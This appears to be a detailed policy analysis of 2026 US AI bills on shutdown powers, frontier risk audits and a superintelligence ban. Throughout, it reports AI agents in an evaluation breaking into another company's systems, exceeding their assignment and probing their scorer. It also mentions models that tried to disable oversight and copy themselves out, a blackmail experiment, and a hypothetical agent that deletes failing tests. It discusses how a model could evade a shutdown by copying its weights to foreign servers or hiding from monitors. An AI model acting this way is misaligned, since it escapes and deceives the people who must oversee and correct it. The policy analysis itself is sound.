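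CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop the system from running;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down entirely.

The bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take and doesn't require companies to practise one. CISA would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due after 180 days, three months after the binding rules.

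A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
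- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control: an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These are more serious than much of what S. 2938 would count as loss of control.

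But they are only examples, and the general definition is very broad. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent deletes the tests the software keeps failing. The agent has pursued a goal nobody intended, a passing result instead of working software. Read literally, the bill would give the company 15 days to report this to the government. This definition, unlike the broad one in S. 2938, would trigger a reporting duty and a power to shut the system down. CISA could therefore receive thousands of trivial reports and miss an important one.

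The damage trigger could also cover some misuse. If someone tricked a model into helping with a poisoning that killed ten people, the developer would not have intended the model to help. The government could then act, but only after the deaths.

### From an emergency order to an appeal

The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Some supporters described a wider power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the launch announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, credible risk appears only in a list of measures the secretary must consider when writing the rules. But three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage, so the government could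 often act before anyone was hurt.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The milder measures on the secretary's list include slowing the system down, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure addresses a worry that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised about businesses that rely on a model the government shuts down. For example, a hospital that used the model to sort test results would need another way to do so that same day. The bill requires the developer to notify users as soon as practicable, but does not guarantee them any warning.

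The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency explained that officials would have no shutdown button and no direct access to the developer's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through audits, inspections or similar means. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

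After the secretary orders a shutdown, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if the secretary doesn't respond. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The court could presumably suspend the order before it rules, but the bill doesn't address this. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders, so a company that had fixed the problem might need the secretary's permission to switch its model back on. The sponsors should add an expiry date that the secretary can extend by showing that the danger remains.

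A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For the company in the earlier example, which spent about $417 million training its model, the maximum fines would exceed that cost after 21 days. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, so a company that went 30 days without a working shutdown capability could be fined up to $60 million. These amounts are maximums, whereas S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million a day. The secretary could impose a much smaller fine on a company that had acted in good faith or disclosed the violation voluntarily.

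The bill's exception for technical defects could undermine the whole scheme. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails when the company tries to use it arguably has a technical defect, so the company could leave a dangerous model running for weeks while it made repairs and owe no penalty.

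### Would the bill have applied to the attack on Hugging Face?

The launch announcement said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the attack. Lieu made a similar claim on X, calling the bill "urgent, common-sense legislation" for a model that had gone rogue and escaped its guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Three parts of the bill's text conflict with these claims.

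Anadolu Agency reported that OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that was still in internal testing. Both probably cost more than $100 million in computing. But OpenAI was not offering the unreleased model to anyone, so on a straightforward reading of the bill it had no duties regarding that model. The revenue test is also an obstacle if the bill counts each model separately, because the unreleased model had earned nothing, and neither had any other model that first went on sale in 2026.

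The exclusion for testing is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI said the attack happened during "an internal evaluation" that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an evaluation is structured testing in the ordinary sense.

One could reasonably argue, however, that the test ended when the agents escaped, making the attack an incident outside testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents' environment was no longer controlled once they had broken into another company's systems. They were also trying to learn how the scorer worked, which was not the goal OpenAI had set them. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court might accept the argument, but the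 bill would still not cover the unreleased model, which fails the coverage tests.

So the bill probably would not have applied. If it had, it still could not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week. OpenAI knew by 21 July, when it disclosed the breach. With a fifteen-day deadline, its report might not have reached the government until 5 August, 23 days after the agents' last recorded messages. A deadline that long is hard to reconcile with an emergency power. A first notice within a day or two, with details to follow, would suit such a power better.

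The bill fits the breach poorly because it was drafted before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The copy that Lieu's office published bears a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach may still explain why the sponsors introduced the bill when they did, but the stamp weakens the complaint, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

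The testing exclusion also serves a purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment. Without an exclusion, companies would have to report every successful test of this kind as an incident, which would give them a reason to run fewer. The sponsors could keep the exclusion for anything that stays inside the test environment and remove it once a system reaches anyone else's computers. They would also need to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise the law would not cover the stage at which the most serious known incidents of 2026 began, including the Anthropic cases disclosed a week after the bill.

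The sponsors named a second case, from June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls later that month.

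The bill's emergency power would probably not have applied here either. A tested bypass that has caused no deaths or large losses is evidence of possible misuse rather than of a model pursuing its own goal. The episode does support Lieu's argument that the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting models down, because officials used an export law and in practice cut off American users whom the order did not cover.

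### The objections of Adam Thierer and others

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gave Reason several arguments against the bill in the week after its introduction. He began with the breach, saying that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", and found security flaws along the way. METR later found that the agents knew they were exceeding their assignment, which makes his account hard to defend.

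Thierer also thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He was right about the timing, given the bill's 15-day reporting period. The objection is weaker for an incident that lasts for weeks, or for a model that has started to evade monitoring but that a company wants to keep selling. In those cases the company may know about the problem and have a financial reason not to act, and an outside order could get it to act.

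Third, he argued that regulation creates a "false baseline of safety", where companies that might otherwise have competed to be safer do only what the law requires. This does happen, but the argument assumes that companies would do more without a standard. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed the bill, pointed out in the launch announcement that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. A minimum standard would mostly affect the least careful company, which is probably the most worrying one.

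Thierer argued that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. Reason made a comparison to drones, arguing that China came to dominate the market while the United States imposed years of approvals and paperwork. Thierer gave the example of delivering blood by drone, which he said was possible in Africa but illegal in the United States. Beall replied that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". In his view, developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to release them faster and sell them for more sensitive work.

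Anthropic's suspension of its models in June suggests that a company which runs its models on servers it controls can already cut off every user. Such a company could easily meet the requirement to keep this ability, and the requirement would therefore add less safety than the bill's name implies. Unlike drone makers, AI companies would not have to wait for approval before releasing a model. The possibility of a shutdown order is more likely to affect competition. A foreign bank might hesitate to depend on a model that an American official could turn off overnight, but the Commerce Department's action had already shown customers that this could happen.

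Thierer's strongest objection is that a government-mandated kill switch for an information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress considered emergency powers over the internet in 2010, but the effort ended partly because of similar fears. People now use chatbots to find and produce political information. A secretary who disliked a model's answers about the president could claim that the model was pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill's broad definition would make that claim easier to defend.

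The bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate and report it to Congress, and it allows the company to go to court. But the secretary would also decide the first appeal, and the model would stay off while the company waited. A narrower definition of loss of control and a quick hearing before a judge would address most of this objection without delaying an order in a real emergency.

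The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors described it, the question was about companies' ability to shut down their models, the less controversial half of the bill. The poll therefore provides little evidence about whether voters want the homeland security secretary to decide when to use that capability.

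### Can a shutdown order reach a copied or deceptive model?

DW questioned whether the bill would work, because it would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies and because models might one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. The bill uses fines and audits to make companies cooperate. Whether a model could bypass a kill switch depends on where it is running.

Deception alone could delay the decision to shut down a model that exists only on its developer's servers, but it could not prevent staff from stopping the program or cutting the power. The bill makes concealment a covered incident, but the reporting period begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the bill does not require companies to monitor for one. A company that looked less carefully would therefore have fewer incidents to report. CISA could investigate and issue subpoenas,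 but it would need some reason to suspect a problem. Mandatory monitoring would do more to address concealment than a larger fine would.

Copies of a system would be harder to shut down. Suppose an agent obtains its own weights and starts a second copy on computers rented from a cloud company abroad. The secretary could order the developer to shut down the original, but the copy would keep running. The emergency power applies only to the "covered entity at issue", which normally means a company that offers the system to others. The cloud company would not qualify just for renting out its computers, so officials would have to persuade it to help or rely on some other law. They would face the same problem if thieves stole the weights. If the developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of copies.

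The bill does allow earlier intervention, since unauthorised access to the model's own weights already counts as loss of control. If the company noticed the access and the government acted before the agent had copied anything, a shutdown order would work. An agent can also leave ordinary software on other people's machines that would keep running after the model had stopped. The sponsors could extend emergency orders to cloud and hosting companies, though this would widen the power that worries Thierer.

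Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in the launch announcement that models in controlled tests had already tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Such behaviour is a good reason to have a shutdown power, but it also shows why one is not enough. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the bill but said the risk of human extinction would require more work.

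### Lieu's promotion and the lame-duck session

On 9 November, six days after the election, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that the bill was a "common sense idea" that Congress could pass in the lame-duck session, Broadband Breakfast reported. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking position in the House. Lieu, then the vice chair, ran unopposed, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026).

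The promotion puts Lieu in the leadership that will set the House's agenda from January, but does not give him control over the committees. In a statement published in Random Lengths News' *Rep. Ted Lieu Elected First Asian American House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026), he described the job as giving members the tools they need "to help their constituents and deliver results". The promotion does little for the bill in the lame-duck session, because Republicans run the House until the new Congress begins.

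On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Crowell & Moring listed mandatory kill switches among the ideas with growing bipartisan support, but it thought the AI measure Congress might take up before January was a limit on chip exports.

If the bill lapses, Lieu can reintroduce it in a House where, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so Moran's support would remain valuable. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. That bill could cover the internal tests that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

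## The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act is broader. It would require AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and, if they are large enough, pay for outside audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model. In exchange, states would lose the power to write their own rules on the same subjects. By November Trahan wanted to return much of that power to the states, but Obernolte had not agreed.

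### How one draft became many bills

Obernolte entered AI contests as a teenager, earned a master's degree at UCLA and made his fortune from video games, according to Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). President Trump has endorsed him several times, which could help a bill that needs Trump's signature. Trahan speaks for House Democrats in the debate over AI rules and limits on state laws. Progressives in her home state of Massachusetts objected to her work with Obernolte, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

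They were objecting to a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two members had published on 4 June. It covered AI research, cybersecurity and job training as well as frontier models, and it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

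As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. Its authors split it up, and eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where both sponsors sit.

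Published accounts disagree about when the bill was introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives Thursday 23 July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* dates the introduction to a Tuesday, but the text on Trahan's website has a drafting stamp of Wednesday 22 July. Crowell & Moring give June, which is when the earlier draft came out.

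### Three tiers of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It groups companies into tiers by revenue and spending, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
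| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each model it releases; report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a risk plan; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. It favors the lowest tier because the June draft had set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under the bill.

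The July bill only partly closes that gap. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion and spent it all on training, but has no revenue. It stays in the lowest tier, so it needs neither a risk plan nor an audit. It also needs no release report, because it has not released a model. Its only continuing duty is to report incidents, even if its model is the most capable in the world. The sponsors could fix this by letting spending alone put a company in the second tier.

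The thresholds' second weakness is that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise them by regulation but could not lower them as developers learned to reach the same capability with less computing. MIRI had pointed out this problem to the senators in 2024.

### Risk plans and incident reports

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

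- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The first is misuse and the third is loss of control, so the FRONTIER Act covers both dangers more evenly than the Romney group's bill or the AI Kill Switch Act does.

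Each large developer would write and publish a plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. In it, the company would explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use internally, how it protects the weights and how it responds to incidents. The under secretary would set minimum requirements. Once a year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan. Every three months the company would send the government a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

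A developer of any size would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face by 21 July, so its report would have been due no later than 24 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would have given it until 5 August.

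The FRONTIER Act fits that attack better in other respects too. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and its exclusion for testing applies only to the item on deception. But it never defines loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because it could still shut its agents down once it knew about them. The UN panel's definition would be a good one to use.

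Under the bill, any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident. But an employee who discovers that the company is ignoring its own plan would have no such channel and no protection from being fired. The June draft did protect whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, which is nearly right.

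### Licensed verifiers

The yearly audit would test only whether a company follows its plan. For the largest companies, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and the companies would have to give them access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

A verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The bill itself would not require the company to follow the recommendations, though the department's regulations could. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

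The safeguards are good enough, under the bill, if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates a one in a thousand chance that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If the model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, it passes easily. Many people would still refuse that gamble, partly because the damage may fall on people who do not share in the benefits. The method also works badly for the risks that worry MIRI, because nobody has a credible dollar figure for human extinction. It could also allow a very large risk if the model were useful enough. A fixed cap on the probability of the worst outcomes would be safer, although verifiers would struggle to measure that probability.

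The companies would also choose and hire their own verifiers. Only about five companies would have to buy verification, so a verifier that offended one would lose one of its few possible clients. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to counter this, and it requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes one reason to be careful.

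### The commerce secretary's emergency order

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, the chance must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would limit the power to cases where the harm itself is close. The sponsors should make clear which meaning they intend.

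The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Until the secretary decides, no court can review the order unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

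A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making new findings, and the company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison. Because the orders expire, the power is easier to defend than the homeland security secretary's power under the AI Kill Switch Act. But 45 days without access to a court is a long time for a company whose main product is offline.

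The section would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground. An administration could not lawfully avoid the required findings by informally pressuring a company to withhold a model.

### The bargain over state laws

Obernolte accepted these duties in exchange for preemption. In 2025 he had supported a moratorium on state AI laws that would have replaced them with almost nothing, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies and accepted limits on the states to get it.

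The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as the clause's targets, although "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force. States could still protect children, regulate those who use AI, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

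The July bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, which would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data. But it has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

A federal rule of this kind is a ceiling because states cannot require more than Congress does, whereas a federal floor would let them go beyond the federal minimum. Suppose a state requires every frontier model developer to have an outside expert judge its safeguards every six months. A company there that has earned $300 million over the past three years, about $100 million a year, and spent $2 billion developing AI would be "large" but not "very large" under the July bill. The June draft's audits applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in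 Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| | Federal audit | The state's rule | Audits over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | None, as revenue is too low | Suspended for three years | 0 |
| July bill | Once a year, on compliance with the company's plan | Void, with no time limit | 3 |
| Trahan's November version | Once a year, if she keeps that duty | Stands, because it is stricter | 6 state, 3 federal |

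Under the July bill, the state's only role would be to have its attorney general request the company's reports and sue if the company skipped the federal audit. The state could not require a second audit each year, or an audit that judged whether the plan was good enough.

A floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. A state might, for example, require audits every six months but let companies use auditors who own shares in them. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual requirements.

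### The arguments for one national rule and for state laws

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of fifty state laws would put the United States behind China. So far the patchwork is small. Trahan's office named three state laws, and CSIS found that the proposals that passed are the modest ones that mirror what companies already do. A company that spends billions on development can afford to comply with all three.

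A better argument is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If state rules differ, the developer will probably build to the strictest one, and that state's legislature then decides for everyone. A frontier model that could help with a biological attack is also a national danger, and the federal government has classified knowledge that states lack. Trahan's office said of the June draft that a single standard enforced by both state and federal governments would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure" (Office of Lori Trahan (2026)).

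State attorneys general would, however, enforce minimum requirements written by the Commerce Department. If the department wrote weak ones, the attorneys general could not demand more. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The White House has opposed such rules in Republican states too.

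Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI law that would require public safety plans and incident reports. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary can't show why people voted as they did, but it suggests that supporting AI regulation did not ruin his chances. If Utah ever passed his bill, the FRONTIER Act would void its core.

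Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Nearly every federal proposal on catastrophic risk since 2023 has lapsed or is waiting in committee, which supports his argument.

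The July text has two gaps that even supporters of a national rule should want to close. One is that preemption of state laws would begin before the federal requirements are in place. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, preemption would begin that day, but companies would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their plans and arrange their first audits, and the licensed verifiers would start later still. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws stand until their federal replacements are ready.

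The other gap is in incident reporting. The clause stops states from requiring incident reports about any "AI model", while the federal duty applies only above 10²⁶ operations. A state could not require the maker of a smaller biology model to report a dangerous accident, and the federal government would not require it either.

LawAI thought Congress should reject the June draft but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports Obernolte's effort, told Saxena's audience in September that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, the main issue left to settle is how far the bill should preempt state law.

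### Trahan's rewrite and a rival outline

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version, which would preempt weaker state laws but keep stricter ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later she had still not published the bill text, Broadband Breakfast reported. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. The July bill covers internal use in general but has no specific duties for companies that use AI systems to build the next model.

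Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. He may be reluctant because preempting only weaker state standards would give the industry almost nothing, since a company that meets the federal standard usually meets those as well. Trahan needs his help less because Democrats will control the House, but she will still need Republican support in the Senate and Trump's signature. A September draft in the Senate also contained preemption.

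Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. There is no sign that the hearing took place. The bill had gained 11 cosponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it will lapse in January along with the other pending bills.

Another bipartisan group may offer an alternative. Lau and colleagues report that in November Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of their own proposal. Jacobs championed the nuclear provision in the 2024 defence law, and Beyer sponsored the 2023 bill behind it. The outline is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act, but it has a Republican backer, which Trahan's new version so far lacks.

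## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that outperforms people across most domains, whereas the FRONTIER Act would regulate how companies build powerful models. The Sanders-Casar bill would also halt development of the largest models until a new federal department had written rules for them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

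### From data centres to superintelligence

Sanders began with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill's findings, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote the 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also quote a later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. A construction freeze would have slowed the growth of computing power, but companies could have kept training larger models in the data centres they already had.

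In June, Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in a letter to the two companies. A few weeks later, he and Sanders announced their ban in a release that quoted older safety pledges by AI companies and did not mention any reply to the letter.

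The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, and it still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Its numbers have since been reported as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* both date the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. The release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming".

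### How the definition changed

The correct date matters because the sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between the two events. The earlier definition is in their one-page summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), and the later one is in the press release for the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

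| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds humans across "most domains" |
| Systems that are easy to modify to that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous capability | Can disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

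In both versions, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the cognitive test or the danger test. An obedient system that outperformed people at nearly everything but could not alter itself would therefore be illegal, although it would not meet the definition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". This defines superintelligence by whether people can control it, whereas the published wording defines it by what the AI is able to do. The two definitions can cover different systems, since even a fairly simple computer worm can be very hard to stop. The sponsors probably based theirs on the AI's abilities because a regulator can try to measure those in advance, while people may not find out that a system is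 uncontrollable until somebody fails to control it.

### Could a model on sale in 2026 qualify?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the wording the sponsors published that day, a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks counted as superintelligence, so the bill would arguably ban Astra as Brockman described it.

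The later wording mostly avoids this, because a system has to exceed people, and in most domains. But it doesn't specify which people. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 40 fields, and it beats the average adult in 35, a working professional in 22 and the best specialists in 5. "Most" means at least 21, so the model is superintelligent if the standard is the average adult or the professional, but falls far short if the standard is the best specialists. A strong model of 2026 might well qualify under the average-adult standard. The sponsors should name the comparison group in the text, and leading specialists would be closest to what most researchers mean by "superintelligence."

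No model on sale in 2026 is known to meet the danger test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into company networks, but that is far short of being able to destroy or disempower humanity. The September change also narrowed the test. A model that could run a large disinformation campaign might be said to "undermine" the government, but it could hardly overthrow it.

Existing models are much more likely to fall under another part of the bill. Casar told reporters that this part would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Developers could not rule out that some of the models they released in 2025 could help with such weapons. Read literally, the deception criterion covers almost any chatbot, because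 a chatbot that can play a liar in a story can write a convincing lie.

Accounts differ on how the bill would treat these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, while *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists the ability to self-modify as a warning sign. The release says the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which is probably right. But the list of precursors would give the department plenty of grounds to take a particular model off the market if it wanted to.

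### Who decides about a system that does not exist yet?

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, to enforce the ban. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The ban covers developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, so the department would have to judge plans for systems that do not yet exist. This would be harder than judging a finished system against a published list of tests, because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Officials would have to predict the result from the amount of computing, the training methods and the abilities of smaller models. They would sometimes approve a plan that would lead to superintelligence and sometimes block one that would not. The precursor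 list makes more sense given this uncertainty, as a way to stop a company one or two steps before it develops superintelligence.

Courts would often make the final decision, because the penalties include prison. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could get up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Suppose engineers warn an executive that the next training run has a one in ten chance of producing a system that exceeds people in most fields, and she approves it anyway. If it does, a jury would have to decide whether one in ten was a substantial risk and whether the system really did exceed people. Her lawyers would argue that "human cognitive performance" is too vague, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what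 they forbid.

Publishing the tests in advance would give fair notice. It would also tell companies, and perhaps the models themselves, which results to avoid.

### The pause on advanced AI

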